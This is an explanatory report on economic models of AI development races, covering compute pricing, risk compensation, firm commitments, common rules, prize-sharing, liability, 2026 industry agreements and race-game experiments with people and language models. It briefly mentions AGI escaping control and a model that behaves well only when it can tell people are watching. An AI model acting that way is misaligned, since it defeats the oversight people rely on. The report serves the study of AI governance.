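In equilibrium with two identical firms, more expensive compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Below that value, a tax on compute makes the race more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues did not prove this mathematically, but the rule held for every combination of values they tested.

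Nobody knows θ for AGI. The paper points to language models whose helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as the models grew, which would favour cheap compute. But refusing harmful requests is much easier to train and measure than staying under human control, and keeping a model under control could get harder as capability grows even if training it to refuse does not.

### Subsidies for one firm

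A government or cloud provider could also offer discounted compute to only one firm. Jensen and colleagues find that if the discount is large enough, the probability of a safe outcome approaches 1, because the favoured firm is so far ahead that it can use its discounted compute for safety instead of performance. This result assumes that firms care only about winning. A firm that also values performance for its own sake will keep spending on it after its rivals have given up.

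Unless θ is fairly low, the probability of a safe outcome falls at first as one firm's compute gets cheaper, and recovers only when the discount becomes very large. Starting with a modest subsidy and building up to a large one can therefore increase the risk in the meantime.

The effect of a compute subsidy on safety also depends on which firm receives it. Jensen and colleagues compare two firms, one of which gets twice as much performance from the same compute, and offer either of them compute at half price. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the more productive firm is safer than helping the other whenever θ is above −1, which covers every case in which capability makes safety harder. A larger lead reduces the pressure on the leader, while helping the laggard narrows the gap and leads both firms to take less care over safety. If each firm's system is a separate source of danger,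 helping the more productive firm is safer only when θ is high enough. At low values, both firms are willing to invest in safety, and widening the gap leads the laggard to neglect it. At very high values, subsidising neither firm is safest.

Helping the more careful firm often backfires. Suppose one firm judges the difficulty of safety correctly and its rival thinks safety is easier than it is. If the rival is only somewhat overconfident, subsidising the rival can be safer. A subsidy for the careful firm makes the rival cut back on safety to keep up, whereas a subsidy for the rival relieves the pressure on it, and the careful firm won't sacrifice as much safety in response. Helping the careful firm is reliably better only when the rival thinks safety is almost trivial and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the firms instead differ in how much they fear a disaster, helping the less fearful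 one is safer under many of the values tested.

All these subsidies lower the price of compute no matter how a firm uses it. In a plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen concludes that changing prices alone does not look especially promising, and that a discount for firms that pass a safety audit would probably work much better. Such a discount would reward safety directly, but the auditor would have to be able to tell whether a firm was safe.

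### When firms spend a safety gain on speed

Better safety methods may not avoid these problems, even though they cost the firms nothing, because firms may respond to a safer technology by using it less carefully. Economists call this risk compensation. The best-known example comes from the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

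Suppose researchers in the baseline model discover a method that halves the doom risk at every split between speed and safety. The table shows how two firms respond.

| Doom loss D (prize = 1) | Risk before | Risk after, if speed stayed the same | Risk after firms adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| 3 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| 9 | 14.3% | 7.1% | 9.5% |

In each row the firms roughly double their speed shares, because the new method halves the damage done by each cut in safety spending. This cancels more than half of the safety improvement at D = 3, and five-sixths of it when the firms fear nothing from catastrophe beyond losing the prize. As shown earlier, a method that raised the chance of survival by the same percentage at every split would leave their speed unchanged, so the full improvement would remain.

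Extra safety work can fail to reduce risk even when a lab has no competitors. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a single lab that chooses how capable a system to deploy while outsiders do the safety work. A survival probability of e^(−C/S) fits the essay's assumptions, where C is capability and S is the amount of safety work. If the lab thinks life without AI is as bad as catastrophe, it maximises C × e^(−C/S) by setting C equal to S. The probability of survival is then 37 percent however much safety work the outsiders do.

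Safety work looks worse if the lab values life without AI, because better safety can lead it to deploy a system it would otherwise have held back. Suppose the lab values life without AI at 1 and catastrophe at 0, and each unit of capability adds another 1. With S = 1, the system is too dangerous to deploy, so survival is certain. With S = 2, the lab deploys one unit of capability and survives with probability 61 percent. With S = 4, it deploys three units and the probability falls to 47 percent. In the essay's analogy, if planes still crashed as often as the first prototypes did, almost nobody would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes.

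Flying eventually became safe because there is a limit to how much anyone gains by flying recklessly. The same thing happens in the example if the lab can build or use at most three units of capability. Once it reaches that limit, it can't turn further safety gains into more capability, and with S = 12 the probability of survival is 78 percent. So outside safety work first lowers the chance of survival and later raises it.

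Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and co-authors reached a similar conclusion for competing firms in 2022. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes their model, in which each firm picks a point on a curve showing the best performance available at each level of safety. A breakthrough shifts the curve so that the same performance becomes safer, but firms then trade safety for more performance to beat their rivals, which can cancel the whole safety gain. Total safety starts to rise only when the breakthrough is large enough to take firms to a level of performance beyond which further improvement is prohibitively expensive.

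Firms that care little about safety may already be going as fast as they physically can, so any improvement in safety methods reduces the risk they pose. Somewhat careful firms can still speed up, so only very large improvements are sure to reduce theirs. In the table, the least fearful firms waste the most of any safety improvement because they also had room to speed up. Even they were holding back, since a firm whose system causes catastrophe wins no prize. The effect of better safety methods on the real industry depends on whether companies are already at their physical limit or would go faster if the technology seemed safer.

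Modeling Cooperation, the group that built an interactive version of the model, says that an improvement would increase total risk only under restrictive assumptions, and that this is unlikely in practice. It adds that safety research may also help firms push the performance boundary outwards, in which case some of the risk compensation returns.

For the two states in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, safety improvements backfire only while the technology is still fairly dangerous. Past a certain level of safety, every further improvement helps, and that level is lower when the states are more hostile to each other. Hostile states will accept the riskiest version of a technology anyway, so making it safer can't tempt them to take more risk. Friendlier states may respond to the improvement by abandoning a cautious version they would otherwise have kept.

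Training AI models on human ratings of their answers made them more reliable, and *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that this may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. This conjecture is plausible but would be hard to test, because nobody can observe what the labs would have released without the method.

### Larger safety budgets in a race

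Gan calculates how much of a gain three racing labs would give back in the scenario described earlier, where safety research normally gets 5 percent of compute. He imposes a larger safety share on every lab and lets each one choose its research share again.

| Safety share imposed on each lab | Research share the labs choose | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% |
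| 25% | 75% | 53.6% |

When the labs devote 25 percent of their compute to safety, they put the rest into capability research and leave none for customers. With more compute, they would go even faster. If they had kept their research share at 50 percent, the probability of catastrophe would have been about 46 percent, judging by Gan's figures for more productive safety research. The extra speed therefore cancels roughly a quarter of the reduction in risk. The larger safety budget is still worth having because it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 20 percentage points.

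The result is similar if safety research becomes more productive instead of larger. If each month of it yields 1.25 times as much knowledge, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 63 percent at an unchanged speed. But the labs respond by raising their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the probability falls only to 66 percent. With twice the yield, they raise that share to its 95 percent limit, and the probability is 44 percent, compared with 32 percent at an unchanged speed. Across the cases Gan tries, the labs' added speed cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

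Labs speed up because knowledge gained earlier has already removed much of the danger, leaving less for another month of delay to remove. At a research share of 50 percent, a 10 percent higher yield lowers the value of that extra month by only 2 percent. But, as when more labs join the race, a small change is enough to make labs go considerably faster.

Labs also speed up if safety research becomes *less* productive. At three-quarters of the original yield, they again race at the 95 percent limit and the probability of catastrophe rises to 89 percent, because delay then produces too little knowledge to justify falling behind. Gan's original yield is close to the point where delay is most valuable to racing labs, so the finding that better methods make labs hurry depends on his calibration.

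Gan imposes the safety shares because the labs in his model ignore customer revenue, and if left to choose, they would unrealistically give safety all the compute that now serves customers. A real lab would resist losing that revenue and might slow its research to keep some of it, in which case a compulsory safety share would reduce the risk by more than the table shows.

### Customers who pay for safety

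Many people in the industry would object that a company that neglects safety should lose sales, because businesses don't want a chatbot that insults their customers or invents legal advice. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how strong this incentive is. In the model, one company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Accidents cost those firms money through damaged reputations or fines, and both the provider and the firms can pay for extra safety training to reduce accidents.

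In this market, competition among the firms that use the model generally increases their safety spending. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, so each firm spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. In the race to AGI, by contrast, firms take business from each other by cutting safety.

But the provider may spend too little on safety training, because the training benefits every firm that uses the model and the provider recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates with each one. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid for more, but they don't do so when each bargains separately. As more firms compete, total safety can fall at first and then rise, because each firm earns and invests less while the provider can spread its work over more users.

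Regulation works better in Tsoy's model than in the race models. A minimum safety standard never reduces investment, though a very strict one can drive firms to stop using AI or the provider to leave the market. Heavier fines also increase safety spending, with diminishing effect. If the accident rate is inversely proportional to the amount of safety data, and firms already collect some of their own, making accidents four times as costly doubles the total safety data used for each firm's model, including the provider's contribution. The effect of a subsidy depends on who receives it. While firms are still paying for their own safety training, a modest subsidy to the provider leaves the total unchanged, because the firms cut back by as much as the provider adds.

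Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and models only smaller errors that become predictably rarer with more training data. The exclusion matters. Firms invest in safety because an accident hurts only the firm that has it, but a catastrophe would hurt everyone. A company that makes catastrophe less likely protects its rivals' customers as much as its own, so it gains no competitive advantage. Customers also learn which chatbots make mistakes by using them, but they can't learn that way which company's AGI would escape control.

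Customer demand can still reduce catastrophic risk where the same work prevents both kinds of failure. For example, a method that makes a model follow its user's instructions more faithfully might also make a far more capable system easier to control. The earlier overlap example showed that even a little safety work that also helps a firm win can cut the doom risk substantially. Demand does not reduce the risk from dangers that appear only in systems more capable than any on sale, or from a model that behaves well for customers because it can tell when people are watching.

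## Commitments, common rules and liability

A firm can bind itself to a slower pace without a regulator, and doing so changes what its rivals gain by hurrying. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that such commitments can improve welfare in some environments. As UChicago Harris describes the reasoning, once a company convincingly commits to caution, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave everyone in the race better off.

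### One firm binds itself

The table shows what happens in the two-firm baseline example, with a prize of 1 and a doom loss of 3, if one firm binds itself to a speed share of 5 percent.

| | Committed firm's speed share | Rival's speed share | Doom risk | Committed firm's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 11.1% | 11.1% | 20.0% | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Rival ignores the commitment | 5% | 11.1% | 18.3% | −0.28 | 0.00 |
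| Rival responds | 5% | 8.0% | 16.2% | −0.16 | 0.02 |
| Same limit for both | 5% | 5% | 14.5% | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The rival slows down because speed is now worth less to it. It is well ahead, so a little more speed adds less to its chance of winning. Beating the committed firm also matters less, because that firm's system is now the safer one. And at its old speed the rival would win 69 percent of the time, so its carelessness would do harm more often. At its old level of 11.1 percent, the rival's marginal gain from speed falls from 1.8 to 1.2, while its marginal loss rises from 1.8 to 2.5. The two are equal again at 8.0 percent.

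Both firms gain, but the rival gains about five times as much, so each would rather the other went first. The committed firm loses if its rival doesn't believe it. The commitment must also be irreversible. With the rival at 8.0 percent, the committed firm would do best to go back up to 9.7 percent, raising its payoff from −0.16 to −0.10. A rival that expects this has no reason to slow down as if the promise would hold.

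A firm can also commit to too strict a limit. A limit of 5 percent is close to the best for the committed firm, but a limit below about 1.7 percent would leave it worse off than no commitment.

### Three labs instead of two

Gan finds that restraint by one lab reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. In his 75 percent scenario, if one of the three labs cuts its research share from 50 percent to 0.06 percent, the level of the common rule, the other two slow only to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe then falls to 57 percent, compared with 6 percent if all three followed the limit. The lone lab achieves 27 percent of the common rule's reduction, mostly through its own restraint, since the probability would be about 61 percent even if its rivals hadn't reacted. Milder restraint does slightly better in relative terms. A lab that cuts its share to 10 percent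 achieves 30 percent of the reduction that the same limit would bring if all three followed it.

The number of firms explains much of the difference from the two-firm example. In that example, one firm's commitment to 5 percent achieves 70 percent of the risk reduction that binding both firms would. With three firms in the baseline model, the same commitment achieves only 38 percent. The other two firms slow from 14.3 to 12.0 percent, and the doom risk falls from 22.9 to 19.7 percent. The committed firm ends up slightly worse off, at −0.44 instead of −0.43, though it could gain from a milder commitment of about 10 percent.

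In Gan's model, how rivals react when one lab slows down slightly depends on the size of the prize relative to what every surviving lab keeps. The slowdown improves the rivals' chances of winning, which gives each of them more to lose in a catastrophe but also makes the contest between them more sensitive to speed. With N labs, the rivals slow down if the prize is more than N(N−2) times what a surviving lab keeps, and speed up if it is less. For two labs the cutoff is zero, so the rival always slows down. For three labs it is 3, the ratio Gan assumes, so the rivals don't react to a small slowdown. For four labs it is 8.

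A commitment does even worse under Polborn's assumption that the most reckless firm determines the danger for everyone. With two firms and the same numbers, the rival slows only from 6.7 to 6.5 percent, and the doom risk falls only from 16 to 15.8 percent. The committed firm's payoff falls from −0.06 to −0.11. The case for committing first is therefore strongest when there are two rivals, only the winner's system is dangerous, and the firm cannot break its promise. The leading AI companies do not clearly meet any of these conditions.

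### A rule for every firm

If a regulator held both firms in the example to 5 percent, each firm's payoff would rise from −0.20 to about −0.01, so each would have reason to want the rule even if it cared about no one outside the race. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that companies' calls for industry-wide rules need not come from concern for the public, because shared limits relieve each company of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

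A firm that wants a common rule may still gain by breaking it. If one firm stays at 5 percent, the other gains 0.03 by moving to 8.0 percent. A penalty slightly above 3 percent of the prize would remove the incentive to cheat if cheating were always caught. If only one in ten cases were caught, the penalty would have to be about a third of the prize.

The temptation is much greater in Gan's scenario. At the pace set by his common rule, a month of delay is worth 0.25 percent, far below the 8.3 percent that a racing lab requires. A voluntary pledge to keep that pace would therefore collapse. Slowing every lab equally doesn't help, because the labs stay in the same order and a secret advance improves a cheat's odds as much as before. Two firms that watch each other closely can sometimes keep a joint pace without a regulator, but only under the conditions described earlier.

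### Publishing every finding

Labs might also slow down without any limit on speed. Gan finds that all labs would choose the common rule's pace if every lab published its capability findings at once.

Publication removes the contest, because no lab can get ahead of the others when they all work from one shared frontier. It also removes the hazard externality, under which a lab with its own system counts all the benefit of arriving sooner but only a third of the danger. When three labs share a frontier, one lab's extra research brings everyone's arrival forward by a third as much as if all three had done it, and adds a third as much danger. The benefit and the danger shrink in the same proportion, so the lab weighs them as it would under a common rule. Average research falls to 0.06 percent of compute, compared with 0.33 percent if a lottery merely replaced the contest.

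This result holds only if labs publish all their research immediately. If a lab published three months late, the head start would improve its odds against each rival by about 25 percent at Gan's contest sensitivity. Any research a lab kept private would also give it a reason to speed up again, and nothing in the arrangement would stop it. Letting inspectors check how much compute a lab spends on safety would not have the same effect as publication, because its rivals would learn nothing they could use.

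Gan leaves out foreign competitors, who would also receive the published findings. His model also leaves out criminals and hostile states that might use the findings, because he treats the danger as misalignment. That omission seems serious for a policy that would give everyone the most advanced methods.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader can share more selectively. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a pact in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps run a similar bargain, in which countries that renounce nuclear weapons receive assistance with civilian nuclear power.

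In one model, two states do research towards a decisive breakthrough. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that harm both. Under a pact between them, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between the two never changes. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard starts its own research, the pact ends and they race. While the pact holds, the laggard gets tested technology for free, the leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first, and both suffer fewer accidents.

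Whether both sides accept the pact depends on the size of the gap between them. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, they accept only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. At one discovery behind, the laggard would rather try to overtake. At three or more, the leader no longer worries enough about being overtaken to keep sharing. This example assumes that losing the race does the loser great harm. When Stafford and Trager reduce that harm by three-quarters, the leader refuses to share at any gap, because it has less to fear from a race. Greater harm from losing can therefore make this kind of cooperation easier.

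It might seem simpler for the leader to pay the laggard to stay out. But the leader would then pull further ahead, and once the laggard was too far behind to threaten it, the payments would stop. A laggard that foresees this will not accept the money. Shared knowledge keeps it close enough to resume the race, and this threat keeps the leader honest. (Payments do work in some cases where sharing doesn't, for example when discoveries are rare and the gap grows slowly.)

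Some pacts hold without inspection because secret research isn't worthwhile for the laggard when the breakthrough is far off, or when accidents are likely or very harmful. The leader's honesty is harder to check. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share one at set intervals, but if it has nothing new to share, the laggard can't tell whether it has been unlucky or is cheating.

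The nuclear record is mixed. Stafford and Trager argue that the promise of civilian nuclear help was essential to getting countries without nuclear weapons to accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they also cite evidence that countries receiving such help are more likely to pursue weapons. Companies would face a further obstacle, because antitrust law normally forbids a firm from rewarding a competitor for staying out of a market.

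### Sharing the prize

A windfall clause is a promise by every firm to give away a large part of any enormous profits it makes from advanced AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds one to the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a firm's enmity measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with doom. Money that goes to good causes is worth something to every firm, whoever won it, so the clause narrows the gap between winning and losing. If firms pledge a fraction t of the prize, and d measures how bad it is for a firm to see profits donated (on the same scale as enmity), their enmity e falls to

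e(1 − t) / (1 − td).

Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.25. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, or 0.5, and its expected payoff is also 0.5. If all firms pledge half of the prize and value a donated dollar at 80 cents, so that d is 0.2, enmity falls to 0.28 and the leader's safety level rises to 0.9. The leader's expected payoff rises to 0.81, even though it gives away half of what it wins, and a loser's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.59. A pledge of 56 percent would raise safety to 1 and maximize the leader's expected payoff.

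More dangerous races make firms more willing to sign the proposed clause, since they have more safety to gain. But a firm whose lead is larger than its enmity is already completely safe and would only be giving money away. Such a firm could block the clause, which takes effect only if every competitor signs. That would do little harm in this model as long as the lead lasted. Enforcing payment is a greater worry, because a firm that has just built the most powerful technology in history might be able to disrupt the courts that are supposed to collect. The paper argues that firms would gain so much from a working clause that they have a powerful incentive to find credible ways to commit, but such ways may not exist.

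In Tan's model, players deploy AGI even at an expected loss. Tan calculates what share of the prize the loser must get to stop them from deploying. With the figures used earlier (an 80 percent chance that AGI is safe, a deployment cost of 0.1 and a doom loss of 3), the share is 46 percent. With a doom loss of 10, it is 49 percent.

Smaller shares may not help. With no sharing, Tan's players deploy at a loss when AGI is worth between 0.125 and 0.875. If the loser gets a fifth of the prize, by his formulas that range becomes 0.21 to 1.09, which is wider. Sharing makes leading less profitable, so AGI has to be worth more before deployment breaks even, but leading is still better than following. Partial sharing works better in the baseline model, because firms there can adjust their speed gradually. If the loser of a safe race gets a fifth of the prize in that model, the speed share falls from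 11.1 to 7.3 percent and the doom risk from 20 to 16.6 percent.

Tan would combine monitoring with prize-sharing. Monitoring reduces the pressure to race in the early stages if it shows that a rival is far from AGI, but evidence that the rival is about to deploy could push a laggard into launching an unsafe system first. Prize-sharing gives the laggard less reason to do that because it makes second place worth something.

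### Making the winner liable

Fear of doom doesn't restrain the players in Tan's model because doom harms the leader and the follower equally. A liability that falls only on the leader does affect their choice between leading and following. Tan proposes that a developer post money before deployment, in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and get it back only if the deployment is safe.

Tan finds that the deposit, forfeited if the system fails, must be twice the doom loss. In the example, a deposit equal to the doom loss would make a player wait until AGI is worth 0.875, the point at which deployment originally broke even. Doubling the deposit accounts for the harm to the other player and raises the threshold to 1.625. He concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin. That sum also leaves out the harm to everyone outside the race.

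A smaller deposit still helps if the firms would survive the disaster. In the baseline model, suppose a firm must post a deposit equal to the prize and loses it if its own system causes doom. The speed share then falls from 11.1 to 7.4 percent, and the doom risk from 20 to 16.7 percent. The deposit raises the expected loss from haste, as a larger doom loss would, and it also makes winning less attractive, which a shared loss does not.

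Losing a deposit is no penalty if the failure causes extinction, because the firm no longer exists. Tan proposes confiscating the money whenever a developer deploys AGI without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. In his equations, however, the developer loses the deposit only if the system fails. If any uncertified deployment led to confiscation, the deposit needed in the example would fall from 6 to 1.2, because the developer would be certain to lose it instead of losing it one time in five. That is still more than the prize of 1, but no longer absurdly large.

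The certifier must then be able to tell a safe AGI from an unsafe one and to withstand pressure from a company with a great deal of money at stake. Tan also warns that a leader may willingly forfeit the deposit if the first AGI brings lasting dominance. He therefore sees liability as a complement to sharing the prize.

### A cautious public developer

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues include cautious public entry among the policies that can improve welfare in some environments. According to UChicago Harris, a government project that put safety before speed could be a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful.

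In the baseline model, the benefit depends on whether the project replaces a private firm or joins as an extra competitor. Suppose it has the same resources as each private firm and a speed share of 5 percent. If it replaces one of three private firms, the other two cut their speed shares from 14.3 to 12.0 percent, and the doom risk falls from 22.9 to 19.7 percent. If it joins two private firms, they raise their speed shares from 11.1 to 12.0 percent because they have another rival, and the risk falls only from 20 to 19.7 percent.

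A new project that had four times the resources and still put only 5 percent of them into speed would lower the risk to 18.6 percent, because it would win more often. The private firms would hurry even more. The project would also have to stay cautious, which a government that saw itself in a race with another country might find as hard as a company does.

### What companies agreed to and proposed in 2026

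Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is about speed, but a call for a slower pace binds nobody, including his own company.

On September 29, the president and the heads of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed a voluntary agreement on safety controls, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes four layers, under which each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord sets no penalties, doesn't require companies to publish their audits, and doesn't mention how fast they develop AI.

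In Gan's model, the accord therefore doesn't change how much each lab gains by speeding up. It could still lower the risk by increasing safety work. If audits led every lab to devote 25 percent of its compute to safety, the probability of catastrophe in a race would fall from 75 to 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4 percent. The signatories say it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time, but even then each lab would choose its own pace. An audit would limit speed only if a lab that failed it had to stop.

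On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. If labs adopted the proposal, it would constrain speed, because a lab that reached a limit without those safeguards would have to wait. It would also make safety work a way to compete, since the first of several waiting labs to prove its safeguards would move ahead. Labs would then have a strong incentive to pressure whoever judged the proof.

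Such a limit needs a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected it to push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. The two companies seem to agree more on the idea of a limit than on how to measure it, and neither has yet made a binding commitment.

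Companies also risk breaking the law by talking about speed. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

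The suit could discourage the kind of agreement that Gan's model favours, although it does not itself limit speed or safety. Gan notes that the accord may also be open to such a suit, because its signatories will meet regularly to set standards. A law that fixed the pace for everyone would largely avoid this problem, since the companies would be obeying a regulator instead of agreeing with one another.

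### Incumbents and foreign rivals

Critics who suspect the companies' motives have a good argument, because a common rule to slow down might be profitable even if AGI posed no danger. A company's support for a slowdown is therefore weak evidence that it fears catastrophe. Under the common rule in Gan's scenario, the share of compute that serves customers would rise from 45 to almost 95 percent, so the labs could sell far more of their existing services while spending very little on research. Gan's model has no prices, however, and he says the extra services don't by themselves show that customers would benefit.

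A common limit also preserves the order of the race, because a newcomer held to the same speed share as the leader has little chance of catching up. The cost of audits and oversight committees is also a greater burden for a small company than for Google. A rule that applied only to the most capable systems would give newcomers a better chance, although in some of the earlier models a closer contest is itself more dangerous. Most of the antitrust experts questioned by the US Chamber of Commerce (2026) for *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption for the companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would at least let the authorities object if talks about safety turned to prices.

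A domestic rule can still help when foreign rivals aren't bound by it, but it achieves less. Suppose that, in the baseline model with three firms, a government holds two of them to 5 percent while the third, a foreign firm, remains free to choose. The foreign firm slows from 14.3 to 9.7 percent, and the doom risk falls from 22.9 to 16.6 percent, which is three-quarters of the reduction a worldwide rule would achieve. However, the foreign firm's chance of winning rises from 33 to 49 percent. Each domestic firm still gains 0.15 from the rule if a safe foreign victory is worth 0 to it, but the gain almost disappears if that victory is worth −1. People who agree on the danger can therefore disagree about a domestic limit because they differ on how bad it would be for another country to win.

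An international rule would avoid this dispute if countries obeyed it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one led by the United States and China. It would cap the scale of AI training and verify compliance, while people kept access to today's safe applications. Unlike the White House accord, it would restrict development directly and bind foreign developers too.

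But the scale of training is an imperfect measure of progress. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in models' capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A fixed cap would therefore permit more capable systems every year. To prevent this, the countries would have to keep lowering the cap or also restrict research on better methods. Limits on research would be harder to verify, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can detect a new idea.

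## What experiments and company behaviour show

Common rules and shared prizes would make firms more careful only if firms hurry because of rivalry. Researchers have begun to study this with a simplified race, played first by people and then by language models. AI companies have started to publish figures on how they use their computing power, and in August 2026 OpenAI paused part of its training for safety reasons.

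### A race over many rounds

The experiments use a game that The Anh Han and co-authors introduced in *To regulate or not*. Two developers race through many rounds towards a large prize. In each round, a developer can play safe, which costs a little and moves it forward one step, or play unsafe, which costs nothing and moves it s steps. The developers also split a small market income each round in proportion to their speed. A developer that always plays unsafe loses everything with probability p, and one that plays unsafe half the time runs half that risk.

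Han and colleagues simulate developers as a population of 100 players and see which behaviour spreads. Players tend to copy anyone earning more than they do, rather than working out their best choice. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their opponent's last move.

Suppose unsafe play is 1.5 times as fast as safe play, and the prize is worth far more than the income along the way. Set the payoff per round for winning the whole prize at the safe speed to 1. Two safe players then get 0.5 each. An unsafe player facing a safe one gets 1.5(1 − p), where p is the chance that an unsafe player loses the prize, and the safe player gets almost nothing. Two unsafe players get 0.75(1 − p) each. If p is 60 percent, a lone unsafe player gets 0.6 and two unsafe players get 0.3 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so unsafe play takes over even though both players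 would get more if both played safe.

Two safe players do better than two unsafe ones when p is above 1 − 1/s, or 33 percent, but safe play spreads only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent. The 3 comes from adding up what a player wins against each kind of opponent. An unsafe player wins half a prize against another unsafe player and a whole prize against a safe one, which is three times the half prize a safe player wins in total, since it wins nothing against an unsafe player. With five developers the second threshold rises to 94 percent, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe player, who then wins.

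The problem can reverse if the prize is so distant that players care mainly about income along the way. Suppose safety costs 1 per round, the players share an income of 4, and nobody checks on them. Unsafe play earns the players more on average when p is below 50 percent, yet those who copy their opponent's last move can keep development safe even when p is as low as 25 percent. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in such cases. However, they count only the developers' payoffs, not the harm an accident might do to others.

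They also tried a version in which a disaster takes the careful rival's earnings too. In the short race this changes almost nothing, because a safe player facing an unsafe one has little to lose. In the long race it helps unsafe play spread. With the same numbers, safe play now needs a risk above 50 percent instead of 25. Careful players earn less when a rival's disaster ruins them too, so fewer others copy them.

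How often players act unsafely also depends on who competes with whom. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) found in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* that unsafe play becomes much rarer if a few players have many connections and most have few. Placing players on a regular grid made little difference.

### People in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each person ran a company racing against one other company. A safe move advanced the company by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Each round also paid between 0.6 and 2.4 points, always more for an unsafe move.

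A winner who had played unsafe could lose everything. The chance of this was the fraction of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The evolutionary model predicts that unsafe play will take over at a maximum risk of 60 percent and safe play at 90 percent. From the second round on, people played unsafe 55.8 percent of the time in the 60 percent group and 56.4 percent of the time in the 90 percent group. Their general willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their behaviour. The researchers had registered two questions in advance, one about the effect of the maximum risk and one about the effect of people's willingness to take risks.

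The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and it played unsafe 64.0 percent of the time. The difference is barely statistically significant in a simple test and disappears in a regression that controls for other factors. The groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up about 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group.

The maximum risk may have mattered so little because a player can win while taking only a small part of it. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, one unsafe move is enough to win. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, that move carries only a 10 percent chance of losing everything and raises the player's expected payoff from 59 to 99 points. If both players are unsafe in every round, each has an expected payoff of about 7 points. Players therefore have a strong incentive to be slightly less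 careful than their rival at every risk level in the experiment.

The other findings came from exploratory analysis. People were more likely to play unsafe if their opponent had just done so, with odds about 2.4 times as high in a simple regression. The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Being ahead was associated with safer play only when both players had just played safe, and even that result depends on which other variables the regression includes. The rules also let losers keep their earnings from each round and spare them the setback, so a player with no hope of catching up earns more by playing unsafe, whether or not they fear falling behind.

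### Language models in the race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same two-player game to seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano and 73 to 83 percent for the three Gemini models. People averaged 56 percent over the same rounds, but their play varied far more between individuals than most models' play varied between races.

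The table shows how five of the models responded to the maximum risk. The human rates start from the second round.

| Rate of unsafe play | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
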